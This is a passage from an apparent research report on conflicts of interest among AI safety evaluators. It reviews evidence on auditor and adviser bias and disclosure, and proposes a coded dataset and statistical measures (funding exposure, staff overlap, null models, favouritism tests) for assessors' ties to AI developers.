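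*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested the theory on 139 professional auditors. Each read five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The gap is modest, but no real fee or relationship was at stake.

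The same experiment did not confirm another part of the theory, the 2006 article's suggestion that auditors are more easily biased when they only have to approve someone else's figures than when they produce their own. Asking the auditors to work out the right figures first made no significant difference. Such an effect would matter for AI evaluators who review a developer's own risk report.

In two further experiments, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. Each adviser then privately estimated the company's value for the experimenters, and could earn a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. In the first of these two experiments, the sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Their bias cost them money, and they still could not correct for it. The buyers'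 advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

Advisers' private estimates did not differ significantly according to whether they had a fixed fee, a share of the gains or the hope of future business. In the last experiment all advisers had a fixed fee, and the bias remained. Spending a few minutes getting to know the client did not significantly increase it. Each experiment had only 56 advisers, so they could have missed effects of money or friendship. But the results suggest that removing a financial incentive may not remove the bias that comes from working for one side.

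### How readers respond to a disclosed tie

In 2012, Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether a trial's funding source changes how doctors judge it. According to NEJM Clinician, 269 American specialists in internal medicine read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous the trial was and whether the summary listed no funding source, the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or a drug company with financial links to the lead author.

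The doctors had more confidence in rigorous trials. But at any given level of rigour, they trusted company-funded trials less and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They trusted NIH-funded trials most. Since the trials were otherwise the same, the funding tie itself reduced trust.

Two later experiments did not find that effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues gave 354 French family doctors one summary each of a real industry-funded trial. The summary either left out the funding, named the company, or named the company and listed the authors' conflicts of interest. On a scale from 0 to 10, average confidence in the conclusions was 0.4 points lower with full disclosure than with none, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers designed the experiment to detect a large effect, so it may have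 missed a small one.

*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* similarly reports that disclosing industry funding did not change how credible Dutch psychiatrists found a trial of a fictional drug, even though they were generally critical of the industry. They were more sceptical when the trial had a positive result, regardless of who had funded it.

The experiments differed in ways that could explain the disagreement. The American doctors each judged three trials, so they may have noticed that the funding varied, while each French doctor saw only one. The American summaries also linked the lead author to the company, which is a stronger tie than funding alone, although the French summaries with full disclosure listed such links too. The three experiments suggest that knowing about a tie can reduce trust but often has little effect.

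Disclosure can also change the advice itself. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough, and made worse estimates than people who were not told about the conflict.

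Advisers who disclose a tie may feel that the warning makes exaggeration fair, or they may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. Suppose a model deserves a safety score of 60, and an evaluator with an undisclosed tie gives it 65. If the evaluator instead discloses the tie and gives it 75, readers who take off five points will believe 70, which is further from the truth than 65. Cain wrote a dissertation on these shortcomings of disclosure and the settings that make them better or worse. According to Management And Accounting Web's summary of an article on auditing by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, disclosure could make auditors more biased, and investors cannot correct for the bias accurately.

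An established evaluator has more to lose than an adviser in an experiment, because its reports stay public and critics can compare them. METR disclosed an employee's job talks with Anthropic and still contradicted the company. The experiment is a reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem of conflicts of interest, but it is therefore a poor guide to how much disclosure would change a published assessment.

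Opinion polls show that people like the idea of independent AI oversight. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, in which 56% of Americans would entrust the development of safeguards to "independent subject matter experts" and 67% had a positive impression of independent verification organisations. They also cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% supported mandatory independent safety standards even if AI development slowed down. Because the questions already call the experts or standards independent, the answers do not show how many people would change their minds on learning that an evaluator had hired a developer's former staff or relied on a donor with shares in that developer.

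### Evidence from the AI industry

Much of the research on the AI industry's corporate influence concerns governments and public debate. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms by which companies can influence regulation. Several also apply to assessors, including the revolving door, paying for research and owning a stake in a regulated company. Others, such as lobbying and political donations, are less relevant to them.

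The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Two people read each article separately. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They discussed their disagreements and settled on a final list, leaving out mechanisms when one of them thought the evidence was too weak. Their early disagreement shows how much judgement it takes to decide that a news report describes improper influence.

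The counts also depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 25 from a collection that experts had shared with one another and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. The revolving door appeared in 24% of the first group and 5% of the second, and lobbying appeared in 40% and 3%. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, but they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency.

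A catalogue like this helps researchers decide which ties to look for, but it does not measure whether those ties bias an assessment. That requires comparing the assessment with the truth or with what an assessor without ties would have found. If a former OpenAI employee joins an evaluator, the catalogue would record one case of the revolving door whether the evaluator's next report on OpenAI was too lenient, too harsh or accurate.

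### How far the evidence applies to AI assessors

The Gujarat experiment is most relevant to auditors that developers choose and pay, such as those companies are to hire under the White House Accord. They will have the same reason as Gujarat's auditors to please their clients. Bias on the scale found in Gujarat is less likely, since an auditor of OpenAI will attract much more scrutiny than an auditor of a small textile plant. But bias would be harder to prove, because two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, while the engineers in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant and compare it with a legal limit.

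Even honest assessments might not change how developers behave. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because a regulator could punish them. An AI developer that receives a bad report from a voluntary evaluator may face only embarrassment, unless the report has legal consequences or a customer acts on it.

Most donation-funded evaluators and think tanks do not have to win a developer's business every year, so the Gujarat figures are little guide to how they behave. The Cochrane ratios do not transfer either. A drug company that sponsors a trial of its own drug is in much the same position as a developer that tests its own model, while a foundation that owns some of the developer's shares is further removed. But Cochrane's finding that standard checks missed the bias probably does apply, so it is not enough to confirm that an evaluator ran its tests correctly. Readers also need to know which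 tests it left out, and whether its conclusions are more reassuring or alarming than its results.

The 2010 experiments are the closest match for assessors that receive no fees, because the advisers in them had fixed pay and were still biased towards the side they worked for. An evaluator funded by a foundation may think of itself as working for the public, which would make it more like the stricter group of auditors, who imagined that an investor had hired them. Goodfire, which is to help OpenAI debug its training, is closer to the auditors who imagined working for the company. Embedded evaluators are in between, because they are supposed to serve the public but spend their days with the developer's staff.

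These experiments also give the best reason to expect that some ties bias findings towards alarm. The sellers' advisers guessed too high and the buyers' advisers too low, so the bias followed the interests of whoever the adviser worked for. If a donor pays an organisation to warn people about AI, its staff may see danger in an ambiguous result for the same reason that another evaluator might see safety. A list of ties can show that both pressures exist, as they do at METR, but not which is stronger.

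The evidence on trust is harder to apply to AI assessments because it comes from doctors, who learn to judge the methods of a trial. Officials and journalists who cannot judge an AI evaluation may rely more on what they know about the evaluator, including its ties. Other readers may ignore the ties, as the French and Dutch doctors seem to have done. An assessor that discloses its ties therefore may not lose much trust, but it cannot count on readers to allow for them correctly.

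## Recording ties in a form that can be compared

Studies of credit analysts and drug trials could detect bias because the researchers had recorded the same facts about every case. Lists of AI assessors' ties are rarely that consistent. If one critic counts former employees and another counts grants, nobody can compare their totals. A useful dataset needs a fixed definition of a tie and rules for when to record one.

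### One record for each link

Each record describes one link between two people or organisations. It gives the two parties, the link's direction and type, its start and end dates, an amount or role, the source, and the coder's confidence in it. For example, this record comes from Epoch AI's list of funders: Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI, grant, $2,740,000 for a public tracker of data centres, March 2026, high confidence.

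Dates matter because people mistake old ties for current ones. *Who funds your nonprofit?* (Uchida, 2026) describes a hypothetical food bank that received a single grant from a grocery chain. Years later, donors see the grant in the food bank's tax filings and assume the chain still supports it.

Existing databases offer models to copy. OpenSanctions' *Entity structure* gives ownership its own record, with fields for the owner, asset, start date and percentage. LittleSis sorts connections among powerful people and organisations into 12 categories. Its *Navigating the Relationship Page* separates donations, which require nothing in return, from exchanges of roughly equal value. This distinction would put Coefficient's grants to Epoch AI in a different category from OpenAI's payment for the FrontierMath problems. LittleSis has no category for access to unreleased models, so a dataset on AI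 assessors has to add one.

A tie between an assessor and a developer may consist of several links. For example, Jaan Tallinn funds SaferAI and is an investor in Anthropic, and either link could end while the other continued.

Confidence can be high for an official filing or a statement by one of the parties, and medium for a news report. It should be low for an outsider's estimate, such as Longterm Wiki's figure for Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. The dataset should exclude suspicions, so it would include RAND's payment to METR but not Gyges's theory about the reason for it.

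These rules would cover the main types of link:

| Type | What to record | Coding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Payer, recipient, amount, purpose | Separate gifts, fees and investments; if the source gives a range, keep both ends |
| Employment | Employer, job title, dates | Record any shares the person kept as a separate link |
| Board post | Organisation, role, dates | Include observers, but mark them as non-voting |
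| Advice | Adviser, organisation, pay | Require a named role; comments on one draft are not enough |
| Family | Both people and their relationship | Include only publicly disclosed relationships of senior staff, directors and funders |
| Access | Developer, assessor, systems, terms | Record free computing power separately, with its value if known |

The rules leave out friendships because coders cannot find them consistently and would mostly record those of people who had been open about them. LittleSis, by contrast, has a "social" category, whose examples include rivals and tennis partners.

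### Three borderline cases

LittleSis' *Adding a New Relationship* puts advisory board members in the same category as directors, because both have a title in the organisation. Unpaid advisers should be recorded, but in a separate category, since advisers usually cannot vote. Rajiv Dattani, whom Bak-Coleman mentions, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. He would have a current board link and a past employment link to METR, and a past advice link to Transluce. An analyst could then drop the advice links and see whether the results changed.

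The dataset should record a grant passed through an intermediary as two links with the same grant number. For example, the Good Ventures Foundation's tax return for the year to June 2023 lists $769,680 to Effective Ventures Foundation USA for Longview Philanthropy's AI policy work. One link would run from Good Ventures to Effective Ventures and the other from Effective Ventures to Longview. Adding the two amounts would count the grant twice, for a total of about $1.5 million. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* warned of the same double counting where national fundraising groups send their money through GiveWell.

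Some intermediaries mix donations, so a coder can't trace the money past them. METR's *Why donate?* recommends giving through the website every.org, which passes gifts on in batches. If the original donors are unknown, the coder should record them as unknown.

The dataset should include every past job with its end date, so that analysts can decide which ones are recent enough to count. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, followed the disclosure rules of the journals they studied, which covered the previous three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. Suppose an evaluator left OpenAI in December 2021 and published a report on it in November 2026. The job would count under the five-year rule but not under the other two. If the evaluator still owned OpenAI shares, that tie would count under all three.

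### What the sources reveal and hide

| Source | Reveals | Usually hides |
|---|---|---|
| Form 990, filed by US charities | Revenue, directors, top salaries, grants made | Names of donors |
| Form 990-PF, filed by US private foundations | Donors, grants made, many investments | What investment funds own |
| UK charity accounts | Trustees, spending, dealings with related parties | Names of most donors |
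| Funders' grant databases | Recipients, amounts, dates, purposes | Grants the funder has not yet added or chose to omit |
| Donor pages | Donors the organisation names | Small and anonymous gifts, often amounts |
| Staff pages | Current staff and advisers | People who have left, shareholdings |
| Archived web pages | Earlier staff, donors and policies | Changes between saved copies |
| Company filings | Directors, some large owners | Small stakes, and most owners of private US companies |
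| Disclosures in reports | Ties the assessor thought relevant | Ties it overlooked or thought unimportant |

American charities must give the names of their large donors to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, but the public does not see them. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* states that private foundations are an exception and must disclose their donors' names. Coders can therefore learn more about an assessor's income from the returns of the foundations that support it than from its own return.

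The public sees these returns late. The IRS's *Annual exempt organization return* sets a deadline about four and a half months after the financial year ends, with an automatic six-month extension on request. The IRS then takes up to two years to publish a return, according to Uchida. If a foundation's financial year ends in June, the public might not see a grant from July 2025 until May 2029. The smallest charities, with budgets under $50,000, can file a short form without any funding data, so a new assessor's return may not show its funding even if it has nothing to hide.

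The forms may improve. *Treasury Announces IRS Plans to Revise Form 990* (Leahy, 2026) reports that the government wants clearer information on fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives money on behalf of a project that lacks charitable status.

Gifts made through donor-advised funds are harder to trace. A donor gives money or shares to a sponsoring charity, which becomes their legal owner, and the donor later recommends grants. The recipient's records may name only the sponsor, so a gift recommended by an Anthropic employee could look like one from a charity with no link to AI. Private foundations have to state whether they gave to a donor-advised fund that they or their insiders could advise, and Good Ventures answered "No" for the year to June 2023. Individuals file no comparable public form. Assessors can ask donors directly, and METR would need to do so to enforce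 its ban on gifts that developers' employees direct.

A foundation's return can also leave some of its shareholdings unidentified. In June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation reported $281 million in Microsoft, $278 million in Nvidia and $193 million in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. It therefore had a large financial interest in one frontier developer's parent company, regardless of any stake in Anthropic. The return also lists a few private companies by name, such as Helion Energy, but it combines $173 million of venture capital into one line and $847 million of private equity into another. Anthropic is not named, but it would be wrong to record this as "no shares", because a fund included in either total could have owned some, and the reported transfer of Moskovitz's shares came two years later.

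The same return lists $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), of which METR was then a part, and $3 million to the ARC Research Institute, a biomedical organisation. A coder who searched by abbreviation and treated the two as one organisation would record more than three times the correct amount. Recording tax identification numbers prevents this mistake.

Donor pages vary widely in detail. METR names its supporters without amounts or dates. The Niskanen Center (2026), a Washington think tank, updates its list monthly and gives the start date, end date, amount and department for each contribution of $10,000 or more. Even on this list, two lines show $1 million from the Quadrivium Foundation with the same dates, so a coder would have to ask whether there was one grant or two.

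Pages also change, so coders should save a dated copy of every page they use. *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* used data collected in early December, but its publication was delayed while the fund updated its database, and a reader later noticed a mismatch. METR's statement of its ban does not mention the looser policy that Barnes once described.

Disclosures in research papers miss many funding ties. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) counted more than 1,000 people whom Meta said it had funded, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. Some authors disclosed industry funding and declared no competing interests in the same paper.

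### What existing trackers count

Transparify's *What do we rate?* describes a system that rates how openly policy organisations disclose their funding, from zero to five stars. The system ignores tax filings unless the organisation's website links to them. An organisation can earn at most three stars if more than 15% of its money is anonymous, and gets zero if its information is over three years old. The ratings measure openness, not independence, so a think tank funded entirely by a developer could earn five stars by disclosing that funding.

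*Big Ideas and Big Money* describes the first version of a funding tracker from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes a militarised US foreign policy. That version covered 50 prominent American think tanks over five years. The tracker counts money from foreign governments, the US government and large Pentagon contractors, sources the institute chose partly because of its own mission. It leaves out private foundations, so it would miss Coefficient Giving's support for AI policy work.

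When donations are reported as a range, the tracker counts the lowest figure. This avoids exaggeration but can badly understate large gifts. For example, the top bracket for corporate members at the Council on Foreign Relations starts at $100,000, so a $10 million gift would be counted as $100,000.

Bak-Coleman's graph of November 2026 is the closest thing to a map of AI assessors' ties. It shows ties such as investments, donations and staff moves between the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members and AI companies, charities and billionaires. Readers can trace each connection to its original source. He calls the graph "by no means exhaustive", and says he used AI extensively to build it and would welcome corrections.

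Bak-Coleman's post does not explain what qualifies as a link or how large a grant has to be to count. He names the Center for Democracy & Technology as an exception among the members, many of which grew on money from effective altruists. Yet Good Ventures gave it $27,472 for a fellowship on AI risks in the year to June 2023. He was reasonable to treat it as an exception, because Good Ventures gave Georgetown's CSET about 650 times as much that year. But a graph that drew the same line for every grant would make the two organisations look equally connected to Good Ventures.

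### Why open organisations look more entangled

Critics can find more of an organisation's funding ties if it publishes its donors. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) ranks the Center for a New American Security second for money from Pentagon contractors in 2024, with $1.42 million. The American Enterprise Institute is not in the ranking because it names no donors, although a moderator at one of its events thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support. About 40% of the 75 think tanks now in the tracker disclose no donors.

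Industry ties often go undisclosed in academic research too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 papers on social media in leading journals and found that 49% had at least one author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the papers disclosed such a tie, and 42% of those that explicitly declared no competing interests had one.

Even these figures are probably too low. The researchers compared public data with journal editors' CVs and found that the public data showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. They also could not detect most unrestricted gifts, shareholdings or consulting work. The researchers themselves declare a $50,000 Meta grant from 2018 and accommodation that Google and Meta paid for at two conferences. A simple count of declared ties would make them look more entangled than researchers who had the same ties but did not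 declare them.

One remedy is to record what coders looked for and did not find. The Quincy Institute's *All Donors* distinguishes between a think tank that published its donors and took nothing from a given category of donor, one that published no list, and one that named donors without amounts. A dataset on AI policy organisations should make the same distinctions, because recording all three as zero would reward secrecy.

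Coders can also compare assessors using only sources that cover all of them equally. Foundations' tax returns, for example, list grants whether or not the recipients disclose them. Checking those grants against each assessor's donor page would show how much the page leaves out.

### Choosing organisations and checking the coding

If researchers pick organisations because they suspect them, they will find many ties and may wrongly conclude that such ties are unusual. Bak-Coleman chose a group with a public membership list, which is better than picking the worst examples. But he examined its members because he doubted their independence, and he had no comparison group.

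Suppose nine of the Forum's twelve members employ someone who used to work for a frontier developer. If eight of twelve similar organisations outside the Forum do too, the likely explanation is that the field is small. If only two do, the Forum's members are unusual.

The comparison group could include university laboratories, commercial auditors and technology think tanks. Researchers should choose these organisations from an outside list before looking at their ties, and spend as much time searching for each one's ties as for each Forum member's. They should also match the organisations in the two groups by size, because a larger organisation is more likely to employ someone with a tie. In the social media study, for example, 21% of authors had ties but 49% of papers did, because one author with a tie was enough for a paper to count.

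Two people should code every organisation independently, then publish how often their codes matched before they discussed any differences. Two careful people can code the same document very differently, as the readers in Birhane and colleagues' study did. At Transparify, a third person settles disagreements and records the reasons, and the organisation can then challenge its rating. An AI dataset should also let assessors correct their records, but require evidence so that nobody can remove an embarrassing link just by denying it.

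## Calculating how much organisations overlap

With a consistent record of ties, researchers can calculate how much of an assessor's funding depends on a developer and how many people the two have in common. They can also test whether the assessor favours that developer.

This section uses a hypothetical assessor with ten staff to illustrate the calculations. The assessor gets 60% of its revenue from a charitable fund, 30% from a government and 10% from employees of one AI developer. Half of the fund's assets are shares in that developer.

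### Money

The assessor's direct funding share is 0.10, because the developer's employees supply 10% of its revenue. Look-through exposure adds the part of other funders' support that the developer's shares back. For each funder, multiply its share of the assessor's revenue by the fraction of its assets in the developer's shares, then add the results to the direct share:

Look-through exposure = 0.10 + (0.60 × 0.50) = 0.40

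The government owns no shares in the developer, so it adds nothing to the overlap. If the money passes through another foundation, there is one more fraction to multiply.

The 0.40 measures how sensitive the assessor's income is to the developer's share price. If the price falls by 10%, the fund loses 5% of its assets. If the fund then cuts its grants by 5% and the employees cut their gifts by 10%, the fund's cut reduces the assessor's total income by 3% and the employees' cut reduces it by 1%. The combined loss of 4% is 0.40 times the 10% fall in the price.

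Real calculations are often much less precise. The Anthropic shares that Good Ventures reportedly received could make up about 15% or 49% of its assets, depending on which estimate is right. An assessor that got 60% of its revenue from Good Ventures would have a look-through exposure to Anthropic of 9% or 29% from those grants alone. It should publish both figures rather than an average.

Funder concentration measures how far the assessor relies on a few sources. It is the sum of each funder's squared share of revenue:

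Funder concentration = 0.60² + 0.10² + 0.30² = 0.46

An assessor with one funder would score 1, and an assessor with ten equal funders would score 0.10. Dividing 1 by this assessor's score of 0.46 gives about 2.2, so its income is about as concentrated as it would be with two equal funders.

The calculation treats the developer's employees as one donor. Counting them as fifty equal donors instead would lower the figure only from 0.46 to 0.45. The choice would matter more at Transluce, where Anthropic's employees supplied 32% of revenue in 2025. Counting them as one donor would add 0.10 to Transluce's concentration, compared with 0.002 if they were counted as fifty equal donors.

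Exposure does not measure control. The developer in the example cannot tell the fund to stop a grant, so it does not control 40% of the assessor's income. The fund has more power over the assessor than its part of the exposure suggests. If the fund sold all its shares in the developer, the assessor's exposure would drop from 0.40 to 0.10, but the fund would still decide on 60% of the assessor's revenue.

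Exposure does not measure motives either. The figure is 0.40 whether the fund's trustees want the developer to make as much money as possible or bought the shares to press it to be more careful. Researchers should calculate exposure to each developer separately, because a funder's shares in a rival could bias the assessor in the opposite direction.

### People

To count shared people, researchers can start from a table with a row for each person and a column for each organisation. A cell contains 1 if the person has a tie to the organisation and 0 if not. *The Swiss Board Directors Network in 2009* (2011) uses the same kind of table, turned on its side, to map which company boards have directors in common. Here is a small one:

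| | Assessor | Developer | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person D | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the assessor's and the developer's entries in each row and adding the results gives the number of people they share: (1 × 1) + (1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) = 2. A person adds 1 to the total only if they have a tie to both.

Matrix multiplication does this for every pair of organisations at once. If M is the table, its transpose, Mᵀ, is the same table with the rows and columns swapped. Multiplying Mᵀ by M gives:

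| | Assessor | Developer | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Developer | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Fund | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The diagonal gives the number of people linked to each organisation, and the other cells give the number of people each pair of organisations shares. Multiplying in the opposite order, M by Mᵀ, gives the number of organisations each pair of people has in common.

Network researchers call the new table a projection. It no longer contains people's names, which can matter. If an assessor, a developer and a fund each share one person with each of the others, the overlaps could come from one person with three posts or three people with two posts each. One person could remove all the overlaps by giving up two posts, but three people would each have to give up one.

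The full example is larger. Three of the assessor's ten staff are among the developer's 1,000 past and present employees. A common measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of people in both groups by the number in either:

Jaccard index = 3 ÷ (10 + 1,000 − 3) = 3 ÷ 1,007, or about 0.3%

The assessor's own share is 30%, because three of its ten staff have worked for the developer. The Jaccard index is tiny because the developer is so much larger. Even if all ten of the assessor's staff had worked for the developer, the index would be only 1%. Readers need the 30% figure to judge how far the developer's former employees could influence the assessor.

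The Jaccard index is more useful for groups of similar size, such as the investors in Anthropic and OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) cites data from PitchBook, which tracks private investment. About 300 investors had invested in Anthropic and about 230 in OpenAI, including at least 95 that had invested in both. That gives a Jaccard index of about 22%. The shared investors made up about 32% of Anthropic's investors and 41% of OpenAI's.

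Venture capital firms used to consider it a conflict of interest to back direct competitors. Sound Ventures, one of the first to invest in both companies, got permission from their chief executives. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia now own stakes in both.

This overlap affects how to interpret a common funder. A donor with similar stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI has little financial reason to want an assessor to favour one over the other, but may want it to assess both leniently. However, PitchBook's count gives the same weight to a firm that led a funding round and one that bought a few shares from an employee. The count also depends on how investors are defined. Menlo Ventures, for example, pooled money from many small investors into a single $750 million entity to buy more of Anthropic. Weighting each investor by the size of its stakes would better reflect its interests, but most stake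 sizes are private.

### Comparing an overlap with chance

Three former employees on a staff of ten may sound like a lot. Whether it is unusual depends on how many of the people the assessor could have hired had worked for the developer. If there are 2,000 suitable specialists, and the developer's 1,000 past and present staff are all among them, choosing ten at random would produce an average overlap of:

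10 × 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5

The assessor therefore has fewer of the developer's people than chance predicts.

A null model describes the overlaps that would arise if the suspected cause, such as a preference for hiring from one developer, played no part. The simplest one draws staff at random from the pool, and gives the probability of exactly k shared people by the hypergeometric formula:

P(k) = C(1,000, k) × C(1,000, 10 − k) ÷ C(2,000, 10)

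C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Under this model, an assessor would have three or more of the developer's people about 95% of the time and nine or more about 1% of the time, so only the larger overlap would be surprising.

The result depends heavily on the pool. If the assessor could have chosen from 20,000 people, perhaps because it also needs biologists, lawyers and statisticians, the overlap expected by chance is only 0.5 people. An overlap of three or more would then occur about 1% of the time, so the same three people would look like a sign of preferential hiring. Researchers should therefore decide who belongs in the pool before they count the overlap. Otherwise, they could choose the pool that gives the answer they expect.

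Ties to industry are also common outside the assessing organisations. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for a big technology company or received funding or an award from one. An evaluator that replaced its former OpenAI staff with professors might still have many industry ties, though to different companies. The paper also criticises a policy article because five of its seventeen authors had not disclosed their business affiliations. That number may not be unusual in this field, but readers still needed to know about the affiliations.

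Random draws also assume that every specialist is equally likely to join any organisation. But a few people, such as Paul Christiano, hold several posts, which would create overlaps even if nobody chose them for their connections. A configuration model allows for this by shuffling who belongs where while preserving the number of posts each person holds and the number of members each organisation has. Some versions preserve these numbers exactly, others only on average.

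*How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (2026) compares four null models and finds that the links that count as stronger than chance differ between them, because the models rest on different assumptions. *Meta-validation of bipartite network projections* (2021) points out that even two constructions of the same null model can give different results. A study of organisations that assess AI developers should therefore report which overlaps remain unusual under several models.

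Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. Twelve assessors and five developers make 60 pairs. If a researcher calls an overlap unusual when chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, about three pairs could qualify by chance alone.

An overlap that is no larger than chance can still cause a conflict of interest. If half of all specialists have worked for one developer, an assessor where five of the ten staff have done so is typical of its field, but those five may own the developer's shares. The null model only helps to show whether the assessor has more of these ties than are hard to avoid in its field.

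### Old and indirect ties

A job that ended last month probably matters more than one that ended ten years ago. Researchers can allow for this with time decay, which gives each past tie a weight that shrinks by half over a fixed period, the half-life:

Weight = 0.5^(years since the tie ended ÷ half-life)

If the assessor's three former employees of the developer left it one, three and six years ago, a half-life of three years gives them weights of 0.79, 0.50 and 0.25. The weights add up to 1.54, so the assessor's share falls from 30% to about 15%. It would be 6% with a half-life of one year and 24% with ten years. There is no good evidence for any particular half-life, so an assessor should publish the departure dates and let readers choose one.

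Some ties should not decay, such as shares that a former employee still owns. Talks about a future job are also current ties, but a formula based on past employment would miss them.

Path length measures how indirect a tie is by counting the links in the shortest chain between two organisations. For example, a chain from an assessor to a fund to a developer has two links. This measure is less useful in a small field, where short chains connect almost all organisations.

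A group of social science PhD students mapped who had written papers together, using 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. A chain of co-authors linking a researcher at an evaluator to one at a developer is therefore normal and is not evidence of a special relationship.

The students gave each pair of co-authors a weight of 1 ÷ √(n − 1), where n is the number of authors on the paper. The pair on a two-author paper got a weight of 1, while each pair on a ten-author paper got a weight of 1/3. This kept papers with very long author lists from dominating the map.

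Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were much more central to the network. The companies' researchers wrote more often with their own colleagues. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, yet they made up over 60% of the top quarter by "betweenness", a measure of how often a person is on the shortest path between two others. Most authors with multiple affiliations had changed jobs in mid-career.

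This pattern fits the idea that people who move between companies, universities and nonprofits connect the field, but it is partly a result of the method. Authors usually need at least two papers in the collection to appear under two employers, and authors with more papers tend to be more central anyway. Comparing the network with a null model that keeps each author's number of papers the same would show how much of the pattern remains.

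The students also chose the papers by hand, starting from well-known work and expert reading lists. One reader objected that 200 was too few, since one research fellowship, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers. Fellowships use mentors from other institutions, and fellows may list their university as their affiliation, which could make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that they should repeat the analysis with a larger collection. Their map also shows only co-authorship, and people can write a paper together without sharing an employer or a funder.

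Path length also doesn't reflect how strong each link is, so a fund that supplies 1% of an assessor's revenue counts as just as close to it as one that supplies 60%. Look-through exposure avoids this by multiplying the strengths of the links along the chain.

### A test for favouritism

Even a strong, recent tie may have no effect on an assessor's findings. One way to look for an effect is to compare how tied and untied raters score the same developers. Suppose a tied rater gives its developer 70 and a rival 60, while an untied rater gives them 65 and 62. The tied rater's gap is 10 points and the untied rater's is 3:

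Excess = (70 − 60) − (65 − 62) = 7 points

This is the difference-in-differences method that the study of credit analysts used. With this method, a real difference between the developers would not by itself produce an excess, and neither would a rater's tendency to score every developer generously.

An excess of 7 points calculated from four scores could easily be chance. If each score has a standard error of 4 points, meaning it is typically off by about that much, the excess has a standard error of 8. Averaging sixteen independent comparisons would reduce the standard error to 2, and an average excess of 7 would then be hard to dismiss as chance.

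The test measures only relative favouritism. It cannot show whether the rater was too kind to its own developer or too harsh on the rival. It also would not detect leniency towards the whole industry, which a donor with shares in both companies might encourage.

Shared values are a harder problem. As with SaferAI's Anthropic adviser, a shared outlook could lead a rater to score a developer higher even if the rater received no money. The same outlook may also be why the developer's employees donate to the rater. In that case, the excess in the score would be real, but the donations would not have caused it.

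Researchers could separate the two explanations by following a rater over time. If the excess appears when the funding starts and disappears when it stops, money is a more likely cause than values, which change slowly. They could also include raters who share the developer's outlook but have no tie to the developer, or remove the companies' names from the documents before scoring. Removing names might work for short extracts, but an expert would recognise most developers' policies from a page or two.

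### What published ratings allow

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. For the July edition, seven experts read evidence the institute had collected and graded companies in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six results. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

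Outsiders cannot check whether experts with ties grade differently from experts without them, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The grades would otherwise suit the favouritism test well, since seven people graded the same companies from the same evidence.

The institute says it chose the experts for their knowledge and "absence of conflicts of interest". Its short biographies show that one expert, Robert Trager, has a post at GovAI and regularly advises industry leaders, and that another, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Neither fact shows a bias, but the biographies do not cover shareholdings or research funding, so researchers would need more detail to sort the panel into tied and untied members.

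Confidentiality may help experts grade frankly. To keep that benefit, the institute could have an outside statistician compare the individual grades with each expert's ties, and publish only the result. Seven people are too few for a precise answer, but the institute publishes two editions a year with a largely stable panel, so evidence would build up.

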